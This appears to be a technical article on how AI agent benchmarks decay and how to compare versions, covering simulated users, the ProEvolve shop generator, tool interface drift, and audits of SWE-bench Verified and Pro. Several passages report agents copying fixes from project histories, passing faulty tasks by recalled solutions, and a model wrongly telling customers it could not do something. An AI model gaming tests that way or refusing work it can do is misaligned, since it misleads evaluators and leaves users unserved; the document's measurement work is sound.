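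Some benchmarks are less sensitive to the choice of user model. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5% with GPT-5. The researchers consider the variation minimal, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points across user models, but a five-point difference could still reverse the order of two closely matched agents.

Two simulated users can behave differently without changing the agent's score. On telecom tasks in *UserProxyBench*, the agent scored 0.947 with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but on a separate measure of the customer's behaviour, the two models scored 0.474 and 0.737. The most common fault among simulated users, giving information too early, hardly affected the agent's success rate, while straying from the assigned goal lowered the success rate by 52 points.

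Testers can keep one version of the model that simulates the user for as long as its provider offers it, or use a model with downloadable weights. This keeps scores comparable but preserves the model's differences from real customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went badly.

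### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned container | Changes in packages and the operating system | Current software |
| Hosted copy of a website | Redesigns, blocking and changing facts | New features and the difficulties of the live site |
| Dates and answers computed at test time | Expired dates and old answer keys | Identical tasks in every run |
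| Scheduled runs of a reference solution | Broken tasks that nobody has noticed | Staff time to investigate failures |
| Dated changelog | Comparisons between different versions without warning | Long score histories, unless somebody reruns the old models |

Tasks on a frozen copy of a website stay gradable, but the copy becomes less like the real site over time. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes copies of real websites that can reuse WebVoyager tasks word for word, with checks that each correct answer exists and that changes survive a page reload. A booking site copied in 2026 will still offer the same hotels in 2030, but by then the real site may have a different calendar and stricter bot checks. A high score will then only mean that the agent can use the 2026 design. Testers who need to know how agents cope with current websites also have to run some live tasks.

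Computing dates at test time works well for live booking tasks. Akkil and colleagues replaced the dates of the Bali trip with a stay that begins 20 days after the test and ends 24 days after it. These dates never expire, and the agent never has to click through more than a month or so of the calendar. The task still varies a little, because a test on 5 June gives a stay that begins in June, a test on 20 June gives one that begins in July, and hotels may be full over a holiday. A grader can also fetch the current answer from the site, but a redesign may break the grader.

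Running a reference solution every month shows which tasks have stopped working. For coding tasks, the tester can reapply the gold patch automatically. For web tasks, a script or a person has to repeat the steps. A person should check any failure, because a redesign may break the script without making the task impossible. A successful run doesn't show whether the task has become easier. The tester should also decide which tasks to remove without looking at whether the models under test solved them, as *Back to Basics* did, to avoid the temptation to call a hard task broken.

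A changelog helps readers see which scores they can compare, although it doesn't repair anything. Epoch AI updated its SWE-bench Verified setup to version 2.0.0 on 12 February 2026, after a major change to the harness, the environments and the token limits. It reran key models, whose scores improved significantly, and its default chart now leaves out results from before the change. Epoch also logs smaller updates by date and notes whether it expects them to affect scores.

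### Eight broken tasks and an old model

Suppose an agent solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. Over the next year, eight tasks break, and the agent's skill stays the same. If the tasks break regardless of whether the agent could solve them, the expected loss is 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 points. The actual loss could be anything from zero, if the agent had failed all eight, to eight points, if it had solved them all.

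Say that the agent had solved five of the eight. Its score falls to 55%, and a reader might conclude that it has got worse. Meanwhile, a new model scores 63% on the aged benchmark. Compared with the old model's published score, the improvement is only three points. Rerunning the old model gives a better comparison:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Old model, last year | 60% |
| Old model, rerun today | 55% |
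| New model, today | 63% |

The apparent improvement splits into two parts:

63 − 60 = (63 − 55) + (55 − 60) = 8 − 5

The new model is eight points better on today's benchmark, and the benchmark's decay hides five of those points.

This works only if the old model and its harness are unchanged, so a model with downloadable weights is the safest choice. The tester also needs several runs. If the old model solves 20 of the tasks only half the time, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about three points. Averaging five runs on each date reduces this to about 1.4 points.

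If the grader has changed too, the tester can regrade last year's saved runs with the new grader. Any difference from the original scores comes from the grader, because the agent's work is the same. To isolate the effect of changes in the websites and software, the tester can grade the old model's new runs with the old grader, if it still exists, and compare those scores with the original ones.

Rerunning the old model can't reveal damage to tasks it never solved. In this example, it had never solved three of the eight broken tasks, but the new model might have solved them if they hadn't broken. The tester therefore also needs the reference solutions to find all eight. On the 92 tasks that still work, the old model scores 55/92 = 59.8% and the new one 63/92 = 68.5%, an improvement of nearly nine percentage points.

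## Building environments that change under program control

Agents work in environments that keep changing, so a tester may want to know how they cope when a shop adds a payment method or a service shuts down. Live websites are poorly suited to this test because several things often change at once and the tester has no record of them. Some researchers therefore build a series of environment versions, each derived from an earlier one by recorded changes to its tools, data or rules. When a score differs between two versions, the tester at least knows what changed in the environment.

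The fullest attempt so far is ProEvolve, from Amazon and the University of California, Berkeley. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with one simulated online shop and develops it in 50 directions. The agent under test works in customer service, chatting with a simulated customer and using tools to look up products, check orders or start returns.

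### A shop drawn as a graph

ProEvolve represents each version of the shop as a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows called edges. Each node is a data field, such as a user's ID or the items in a cart. Each edge is either a relation between two fields or a tool call that takes one field and returns the other. For example, the tool `get_cart` is an edge from a user's ID to the items in that user's cart.

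Each change to the shop is an edit to the graph that must meet three conditions. It must depend on the current version, so the program can't add a tool for pausing subscriptions before the shop has subscriptions. Everything the edit doesn't touch must persist. Parts that rely on each other must change together. When ProEvolve took the cart service offline in one version, it also removed five data fields and five tools, since tools such as the one for emptying the cart had no use without it.

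To see whether the graph helps, Li and colleagues had the same model extend the shop 50 times with the graph and 50 times without it. Any two shops extended with the graph shared about 2% of their new tools, compared with 13% for shops extended without it. Tools with different names can do the same job, though, so the real variety may be smaller.

### From an idea to a graded task

Instalment payments show how the steps fit together. The details of the fields and tools below are invented to keep the example short.

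1. **Add a feature.** A model reads the graph and proposes something the shop can't yet do, such as letting customers pay in instalments. It designs the new records (a payment plan with amounts and due dates, linked to an order) and the tools for creating and viewing a plan.
2. **Add a shortcut.** The program takes random walks through the graph to find data that an agent can reach only through several calls. To learn the next amount due, the agent might have to go from the customer to the order, then to the plan, then to its payments. The model designs one tool that does all of this in a single call.
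3. **Remove something.** The program samples candidates, from a single tool to a whole database. The model picks one and writes a realistic reason for the removal and a hint about a workaround. If it removes the new shortcut, the agent has to take the longer route again.
4. **Write the code.** After each edit, a coding model writes test specifications from the new graph, then the data structures and tools, and finally the tests themselves.
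5. **Create a task.** The program samples a connected part of the graph, here a customer, an order and a payment plan. A model writes a goal and fills the shop with the data that the goal requires, such as an order with two payments left.
6. **Set the success criteria.** A model completes the task itself, step by step. At each step, the program records the facts that the model obtained and writes a customer request that calls for them.

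In one of the paper's own tasks, a customer ordered a purple swimsuit and received a grey one. She identifies herself, asks the agent to check the order and then requests an exchange. She moves on to her next request only when the agent has satisfied the current one, and the score is the share of requests satisfied:

score = (1/*T*) × Σ *s*ₜ

where *T* is the number of requests and *s*ₜ is 1 if the agent satisfied request *t* and 0 if it did not. An agent that gets stuck on the third of eight requests scores 2/8, or 25%, even if it could have handled the other five.

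The grader checks whether the agent obtained the required facts and ignores which tools it used. In the instalment example, finding the next payment takes three calls in the first version, one after the shortcut is added, and three again after it is removed. The amount due is the same either way, but an answer key that listed the calls would fail an agent for using the new tool or for correctly avoiding a removed one. A list of required facts doesn't cover unwanted actions, however. An agent that found the amount due but also cancelled the order could pass, unless the tester also compared the shop's final data with what it should be.

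### How many shops, and how sound they are

ProEvolve ran the sequence of addition, shortcuts and removal 50 times from the same seed shop. The paper reports 200 shop versions with 15 tasks each, or 3,000 tasks in total. That count includes the seed once per sequence, so there are 151 distinct shops. A smaller trial with an airline booking service has 300 tasks across 20 versions, 16 of them distinct.

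The program checks each new version for broken links in the graph, compiles the code, and then runs the generated tests. The coding model gets up to three attempts to repair code that fails. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the code carries out the intended change.

Of 7,315 tests on the shop versions, 810 failed. Li and colleagues attribute 292 of these failures to faulty tests, 470 to rare cases that matter little and 48 to real defects in the tools. One missing import broke 36 tests. Real defects affected 6 of the 150 new shop versions and 2 of the 15 new airline versions. ProEvolve discards such versions and generates others.

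The judge gave no failing marks on any criterion in a sample of 45 changes, but only 47% of the changes got full marks for completeness, which requires everything in the planned edit to appear in the code. A partly implemented edit weakens the main advantage of this kind of environment, which is that the tester knows what changed.

The same judge scored a sample of 200 tasks and failed none of them either. But when the researchers analysed the steps that Claude Opus 4.5 failed, they found that about 20–25% asked for something no available tool could do, such as starting a live chat. The customer waits for each request to succeed before making the next, so an agent that reaches an impossible step also fails every later one. If the fourth of eight steps is impossible, a perfect agent scores 37.5%.

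Claude Opus 4.5 also proposes the changes, writes the code, tests and tasks, plays the customer and judges whether the agent has satisfied each request. It had the lowest average score of the five models tested without memory, so there is no obvious sign of bias in its own favour. The greater risk is that it misinterprets a task when writing the success criteria and repeats the mistake when judging the answers, which would fail an agent with the right answer. Having people attempt a random sample of the tasks would show how often this happens.

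### Scores along one sequence

The table shows each model's score without any memory of earlier tasks, with its average number of tool calls per task in brackets.

| Model | Seed | Feature added | Shortcuts added | Parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 (8.1) | 0.65 (12.8) | 0.77 (14.9) | 0.45 (20.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 (4.7) | 0.46 (4.8) | 0.62 (5.9) | 0.37 (4.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 (6.7) | 0.52 (6.9) | 0.49 (6.7) | 0.46 (7.3) |
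| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 (9.5) | 0.63 (13.1) | 0.46 (8.1) | 0.36 (7.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 (3.6) | 0.57 (5.1) | 0.54 (3.9) | 0.45 (3.9) |

GPT-5 made about one tool call per turn in the seed and more than two after tools were removed. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to retries, in which the agent calls a removed tool, gets an error and tries again. The other models made about as many calls as before or fewer, so the retries may be more a trait of GPT-5 than a general effect of removing tools.

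These scores come from one of the 50 sequences, with 15 tasks per version, and the paper gives no error bars. If scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard error is about 0.09 for a version's average score and about 0.13 for the difference between two versions. GPT-5's fall of 0.32 after the removal is then about two and a half times that standard error, while its rise of 0.08 after the first addition could easily be chance. The researchers defend the missing error bars partly on the grounds that they ran the models at temperature 0. That setting reduces random variation in the answers, but it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks, which is larger here.

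All five models scored lower after the removal, but they attempted the same 15 tasks, and an unusually hard set would have lowered every score.

### Does the comparison isolate the change?

Li and colleagues present their sequences of versions as a controlled way to test how robust agents are. Isolating the effect of a change requires showing what the same agent would have scored on the same tasks without it. ProEvolve's published scores fall short of this in two ways.

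The versions follow one another, so the seed and the last version are three edits apart. GPT-5's total change splits up as follows:

0.454 − 0.564 = 0.082 + 0.125 − 0.317 = −0.110

The last step alone suggests that removing parts of the shop lowered GPT-5's score by 32 points, whereas comparing the first and last columns would suggest a drop of only 11.

Even the 32-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the removal alone, because ProEvolve samples new tasks for every version. The difference between two neighbouring versions therefore combines the effect of the edit, any difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks, and chance. The kinds of tasks also differ, because the program builds them only from what the current version contains, so no task should require a cart after the cart is removed.

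Single-edit branches would solve the first problem, because the tester would apply each edit to the seed instead of to the previous version. A fixed set of core tasks would solve the second. The swimsuit exchange, for instance, needs only a customer, an order and the exchange tool, so a tester could run it in every version that keeps them.

| Branch from the seed | Tasks | What the difference from the seed measures |
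|---|---|---|
| No edit | New | How much scores move when only the tasks change |
| One feature added | Core | Whether extra tools distract the agent |
| One tool removed | Core | The cost of losing that tool |
| Feature added, then tool removed | Core | Whether the cost differs in a larger shop |

ProEvolve may already have the tasks needed for the first row. It has 50 sets of 15 tasks for the unchanged seed environment. If the program sampled those sets separately, running an agent on several of them would show how much the agent's score varies when the environment stays the same.

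Core tasks never require the new feature, so they can't show whether an agent would discover and use instalment payments. Testing that requires new tasks, scored separately. Longer sequences are still useful for studying problems that build up over several changes.

### Old experience in a new shop

Without memory, an agent starts every task with nothing carried over from the earlier shop. Its score on a version shows how well it works in that shop, not how well it adapts. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two kinds of memory, giving the agent either transcripts of its five most recent conversations or short written lessons from them.

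Neither transcripts nor lessons helped consistently. Averaged over the four versions, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0.50 to 0.54 with transcripts and 0.57 with lessons, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.50 to 0.43 with transcripts and 0.45 with lessons. After the removal, transcripts lowered the scores of four of the five models. Lessons raised two and lowered three, and Qwen3-235B dropped from 0.36 to 0.19.

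Outdated memories are a plausible cause. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that stored records of how to use a tool become invalid when the tool changes, and that few systems track which version a record belongs to. In ProEvolve, lessons made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to tell customers that it couldn't do something when a suitable tool was available. The researchers attribute this to outdated beliefs about the tools, but the mistake was especially common in the seed, where nothing had yet changed, and in the version after it. The agent may instead have overgeneralized from a few earlier tasks.

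The seed scores also cast doubt on the apparent effects of memory. According to the revised paper, memories come only from earlier versions. The seed has no earlier version, so memory should make no difference there, yet Qwen3-235B scored 0.59 without memory, 0.51 with transcripts and 0.41 with lessons. If the description is accurate, an 18-point gap can arise by chance, and most of the apparent effects of memory are smaller than that. The first version of the paper describes the memory as the latest conversations in general. These could include earlier tasks in the same shop, in which case memory may have caused some of the gap.

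### Fixed tasks and single edits on websites

Two web benchmarks use the designs that ProEvolve lacks. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) contains an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate different periods of the web. The data and the 231 goals are the same in all six, and fixed programs grade the results. One model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, scored between 20% and 28% across the six versions when it read the page's code, and between 3% and 21% when it used screenshots with marked elements. Harder goals can't explain the differences between versions, since the goals don't change. However, the versions differ in layout, search, menus and pop-up advertisements all at once, so the scores can't show which of these affected performance.

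*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) comes close to single-edit branches. It takes 25 tasks on simulated Russian websites and adds 87 variants, 82 of which change exactly one control. In one pair, the agent books the same train journey by clicking on a calendar or by typing the date. The instructions and success conditions stay the same, and the benchmark scores the result from the site's event log, without a model as judge. A drop in success between the two would therefore come from the control or from chance. The public leaderboard combines originals and variants into one score, so the effect of any single control is still unknown.

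### Tools that no longer match their manual

An older benchmark, ToolQA-D, changes only how an agent has to call its tools. In *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 alter the names, parameters and response formats of a set of question-answering tools. The questions stayed the same, and the agent still received the old manual. When it called an outdated tool, an error message pointed it to the replacement.

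The researchers made two altered sets of the tools. They trained one version of Llama 3 on the original tools and another on the first altered set, then tested both on the second altered set, which neither was trained on.

| Model | Original tools, easy / hard questions | Second altered set, easy / hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2% / 45.3% | 60.2% / 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% / 36.2% | 56.0% / 24.4% |
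| Llama 3 8B, trained on the original tools | 70.2% / 29.5% | 20.4% / 9.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the first altered set | 66.7% / 30.3% | 61.6% / 28.3% |

Of the four models, the one trained on the original tools did best on easy questions before the tools changed and worst afterward. In a separate analysis, changing parameters lowered performance more than changing names, and changing response formats had little effect. ToolQA-D isolates the effect of interface changes better than ProEvolve because its questions stay the same. But it never adds a feature, or removes one without replacing it, so it covers a much narrower range of changes.

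The harness can also affect the result. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) added a small repair step between the model and its tools, without retraining the model. This raised a Qwen3.5 model's score from 63.5% to 84.5% on one benchmark of tool calls with altered interfaces. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that neither ToolQA-D nor ProEvolve varies the harness. Their scores therefore apply to a model with one particular harness.

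A test of adaptation should also include changes that don't matter. Otherwise an agent could do well by distrusting everything it knows after any update. DriftBench, from *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), checks whether a system notices that an agent's stored instructions are out of date. Besides harmful changes, it includes 49 pairs in which nothing changed and others with harmless differences, such as a new web address that leads to the same place. ProEvolve has no comparable control.

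### Real changes in software

Software projects' histories supply real changes, so benchmark designers don't have to invent them. *SWE-EVO* (2025) tests whether an agent can update a Python project from one release to the next, working from the release notes. It reuses SWE-bench's projects and test environments, which makes it easy to run, but models may already be very familiar with the code.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of seven projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related code changes. An agent works through the milestones in dependency order, always building on its own earlier code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38%, compared with scores of over 80% on isolated tasks. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but they also broke existing ones, and these errors spread to later milestones. The gap measures the effect of accumulated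 errors only if the isolated tasks are equally hard. A cleaner test would give the agent the same milestones but start each one from the original developers' code.

This design also makes agents harder to compare partway through, because by the tenth milestone each agent is working on a different codebase, produced by its own earlier work. In ProEvolve, every agent gets the same shop.

Other benchmarks use changes in the libraries and languages that programs depend on. *Generative Compilation* (2026) uses popular Rust libraries that had released new versions in the previous six months. Its 30 small projects need the functions that changed. These changes were too recent to be in the tested models' training data, but newer models will gradually learn them, so the projects need regular replacement.

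Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, kept a program's job fixed while updating the version of Python, Node.js or SQLite it used. Their 73 tasks cover 60 documented changes, many of them silent. After one of these updates, a program that used to print `Priority.HIGH` prints 3 and continues without an error. Tests with typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs in the study's main set. Adding one unusual input, based on the release notes, reduced this to 6.5%. When GPT-5.6-luna wrote whole programs, the share of wrong programs accepted fell less, from 71% to 48%, though there were few wrong programs.

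The same weakness could affect ProEvolve's generated shops. A version can pass all its tests because none of them covers the case that the edit changed, and the model that wrote the code may miss the same case when it writes the tests.

### Training on the generator

ProEvolve can produce new shops and tasks on demand. Memorizing an old order number or the answer to an old request does little to help a model in a new shop, because the facts are different. This changes more than disguising a repository does, since a disguised repository still needs the same repair.

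But developers can run the generator too. Li and colleagues printed its prompts in full and plan to release the code. Every shop starts from the same seed and goes through the same kinds of edit in the same order, and the same model writes the tools and the customer's requests. A developer could train a model on thousands of such shops, and the model might learn how these customers phrase things, which facts usually satisfy them and what tends to disappear in the last version. Its score could then rise by more than its ability to cope with real changes, even though a search of its training data would find none of the test's tasks.

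Training on some versions of an environment can raise scores on others. Ishmam and Marino trained models on five of their six web designs and tested them on the sixth. Qwen-3 4B rose from 23.0% to 29.7% and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.8% to 26.2%, although a reasoning version of Qwen-3 4B fell from 29.5% to 27.9%. Training on a single modern design lowered Qwen-3 4B to 17.8%. In ToolQA-D, training on one altered set of tools also improved results on a second set that GPT-4 had altered in the same way.

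Some of this improvement may be real adaptability, since models trained with *TimeWarp*'s method also beat conventionally trained ones on a separate web benchmark, WebArena-Lite. But when the same process generates the training and test versions, a higher score could also mean the model has learned how that process works.

To tell the two apart, the tester needs changes from another source, such as a private second generator with a different seed, different kinds of edit and a different model writing the code. Suppose a new model gains 20 points over its predecessor on fresh shops from the public generator but 5 points on shops from the private one. If the two sets are about equally hard and large enough to rule out chance, much of the 15-point difference probably comes from training on the public generator. ProEvolve's airline versions can't be used for this comparison because they change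 the subject but come from the same generator.

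## Comparing versions and deciding when to retire a benchmark

Testers who change an environment on purpose know they have a new version. Flaws in a fixed benchmark, however, can go unnoticed for years, because weak models fail both the faulty tasks and the hard ones. The flaws start to matter once models solve most of the other tasks. By then, developers have published scores for dozens of models, and users have to decide whether to repair the benchmark, replace it or stop using it. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both reached that point in 2026.

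### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

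In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a detail of the original fix that the issue left open. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type hints in its diagrams. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. The issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another one fails with an import error. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) calls such requirements "hidden naming contracts".

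Another 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, checking for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One task came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three problems in a single function. The task describes only one, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

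The 82 faulty tasks make up 59.4% of the audited set but 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may include more faulty tasks.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, mainly because the company's recall tests had found less contamination in it. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview, Olivia Watkins of OpenAI also praised its harder tasks and wider range of projects and languages. OpenAI audited Pro's tests only later and published the results in July 2026.

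OpenAI first applied an automatic filter to the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and it flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and search the project for conventions that might settle an apparent ambiguity. A researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before they saw the automatic analysis.

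The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarized this as about 30%. It described four kinds of defect:

- The tests enforce details that the instructions leave open.
- The instructions omit a requirement that the tests check and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer.
- The tests cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass.
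- The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The two reviews disagreed most about tests with too little coverage. Engineers chose this as the main defect for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro, it called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers.

### Objections to OpenAI's decisions

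Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI because its recommendation of Pro lasted only five months, and because it published neither audit's labels for individual tasks. Without these labels, outsiders can't check the judgments or recalculate old scores with the faulty tasks removed. OpenAI had also recommended Pro before auditing its tests, although faulty tests were one of its two reasons for abandoning Verified. By the time OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

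OpenAI's models were well behind the leaders on Pro when the company endorsed it, as Latent Space points out, so self-interest is not a convincing explanation for the switch.

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, wrote on Hacker News that all benchmarks eventually saturate and that his team was already building others. He considered Verified saturated at 93.9%, a score he credited to Anthropic, but said developers with lower scores still had room to improve. Mia Glaese, who worked on Verified at OpenAI, similarly told Latent Space that a benchmark is most useful when models solve perhaps 20% of it, and that gains of 0.1 points near the top mean little. The interviewers report that SWE-bench's creators put the saturation point at 87–95%, while OpenAI gave up on Verified at about 80%.

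### Scores above the ceiling

Suppose a model solves every sound task and fails every faulty one. Its score is the benchmark's noise ceiling. If *f* is the share of faulty tasks, the ceiling is 1 − *f*. A model that scores above it must have passed some faulty tasks, and the smallest share it can have passed is

(score − (1 − *f*))/*f*

For SWE-bench Verified, *f* is 16.4% and the ceiling is 83.6%. A model that scores 93.9% must have passed at least (93.9 − 83.6)/16.4 = 63% of the faulty tasks. This minimum assumes that it solved all the other tasks. If it solved 97% of those, it passed about 78% of the faulty ones.

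| Benchmark and audit | Faulty tasks | Ceiling | Reported score | Smallest share of faulty tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, OpenAI's engineers | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 93.9% | 63% |
| Pro, agent review | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 80.3% | 28% |
| Pro, OpenAI's engineers | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 80.3% | 42% |

The ceilings for Pro are too low, because tests with too little coverage make a task easier to pass. If tasks with this as their main defect are not counted as faulty, the ceiling rises to between 75% and 77%, and a model that scores 80.3% needs to have passed only 15–20% of the remaining faulty tasks.

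If a model passes a task that auditors called faulty, it may remember the fix, it may have happened to choose what the tests require, the tests may be lenient, or the auditors may have been wrong about the task.

Recall probably explains much of the result on Verified. OpenAI's tests had shown that models knew some of the patches and some details missing from the issues. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of contamination by task age and found almost no correlation between the year of a fix and how often the ten best public submissions solved the task. But even the newest fixes in Verified were public before these agents were built, so age is a poor guide to which fixes they had seen. For Pro, there is less need to assume recall from training, because agents could also copy fixes from the web or the project's history.

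The chance of a lucky match depends on the detail. A model might well choose the name `get_annotation` for a function that reads type annotations, but other details are much harder to guess. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django issue about a date field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The tests require the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't specify what to return.

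Aggarwal and Hu also roughly estimate how often agents meet such requirements. They found 117 tasks in Verified with tests that go beyond the issue, and the top 30 public submissions solved an average of 31% of them. A score of 93.9% on Verified would require solving at least 74% of those tasks. Newer models may be better at following a project's conventions, but that is a large increase to explain by guessing alone. They suggest asking models to supply the missing details from the issue, both with and without the project's code. A model that needs the code is inferring the detail, while one that supplies "0-0-0" without it is probably remembering.

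Lenient tests are common, but they explain little of the excess on Verified, where the main problem the audit found was overly strict tests. Lenient tests instead inflate scores on the other tasks. The evaluation group METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for Verified, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Maintainers care about more than whether the code works, so this doesn't mean half of the patches were wrong.

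The auditors made some mistakes. OpenAI's two reviews of Pro differed by 49 tasks. When Scale AI and Reflection AI later revised the benchmark, two AI audits flagged 200 tasks, and Dan and colleagues report that engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them. Auditors who start from model failures can also mistake a difficult requirement for an unfair one. *TestJack* (2026) warns that models may all misread a task in the same way, so a requirement can be clear even if every model misses it.

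But many of the faults were real. Of 27 Pro tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any configuration tested before the repair, and 15 are now solved by all the leading systems. One task asks for a list of installed Mac applications. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". After engineers specified in the instructions that the ".app" ending should be removed, all five systems tested solved the task.

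### How overly strict tests affect a ranking

Aggarwal and Hu showed two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests but not the original fix. The models rated whether every reasonable, correct solution would pass, from 1 (the tests check only what the description states) to 4 (the tests depend on how the fix was written). A task counted as overspecified if both models gave it a 3 or 4. On 206 tasks classified from earlier evidence, this procedure caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. The error rate on Pro is less certain because the researchers had no Pro tasks they knew to be sound.

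The researchers then had Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged Verified tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% passed. Some of those patches are probably wrong, since weaker tests let more through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. In four of the five tasks that produced most of these passes, the patches they inspected missed a case related to the reported one.

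If every newly passing patch counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. Of the 30, 28 would change rank, by up to ten places. The gains are upper limits, but they show that strict tests can lower every leading score by several points. The rank changes are harder to interpret because these submissions were already nearly tied.

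Liu and colleagues examined how close they were. The top ten submissions all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only 164 of the 500 tasks could distinguish any of them. Suppose agent A solves *b* tasks that B fails, and B solves *c* that A fails. By their approximate rule, the lead is distinguishable from chance only if

|*b* − *c*| ≥ 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*)

Two leading agents had different results on 54 tasks, so the better one would need a lead of more than 14 tasks for this test to separate them. The typical lead between neighbours in the top 30 was one task, and an exact version of the test could not separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. Separating a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

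Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, considered the opposite error. For the median agent in the top 30, stricter tests from another research team rejected 17.7% of the patches that had passed. Applying these tests reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't tied, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. Faulty tests can therefore change scores considerably, while changes in the order of close neighbours are mostly noise. Larger differences were more reliable. Before the lenient passes were removed, 23 agents were statistically tied for first place, and afterwards a leading group of five stood out.

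### Linking an old version to a new one

When a benchmark's tasks are fixed or replaced, new scores can no longer be compared directly with earlier ones. Dong and colleagues looked at the documents that accompanied 57 leading models and found that only about a third of the agent results could be compared with those of the same company's previous flagship. The rest used a different benchmark, version, subset or harness.

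The simplest way to link two versions is to run the same models on both. Dong and colleagues tried this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. They divided it into an old half and a harder new half, then ran three reference agents on both to link them. The result was within 1–3 points of the accuracy they got by rerunning every old model.

When only the grading has changed, evaluators can regrade saved patches instead of running the models again. Dobrovolskii and colleagues graded the same patches with the tests from before and after a repair. In one task, the old tests required the program to convert text between formats, which the description didn't ask for. Three patches by Opus 5.5 failed the old tests and passed the new ones. Regrading doesn't work if the instructions change, because an agent would then write a different patch.

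Tasks shared by both versions could also link them. Of the 642 tasks in the revised SWE-Bench Pro, 251 changed only through improvements to the common grading code. A tester could regrade old patches for those tasks and compare old and new models on them. But reviewers found nothing to repair in those 251 tasks, so they may not represent the rest. Models have also had more time to see them in training than the others.

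### FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, shows what happens when someone compares versions without a link. Experienced maintainers write its tasks and grading criteria, and a solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes an update with 55% more source repositories and 43% more essential criteria. The reference solutions also change 89% more lines on average. Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions, each at its best reasoning setting:

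| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

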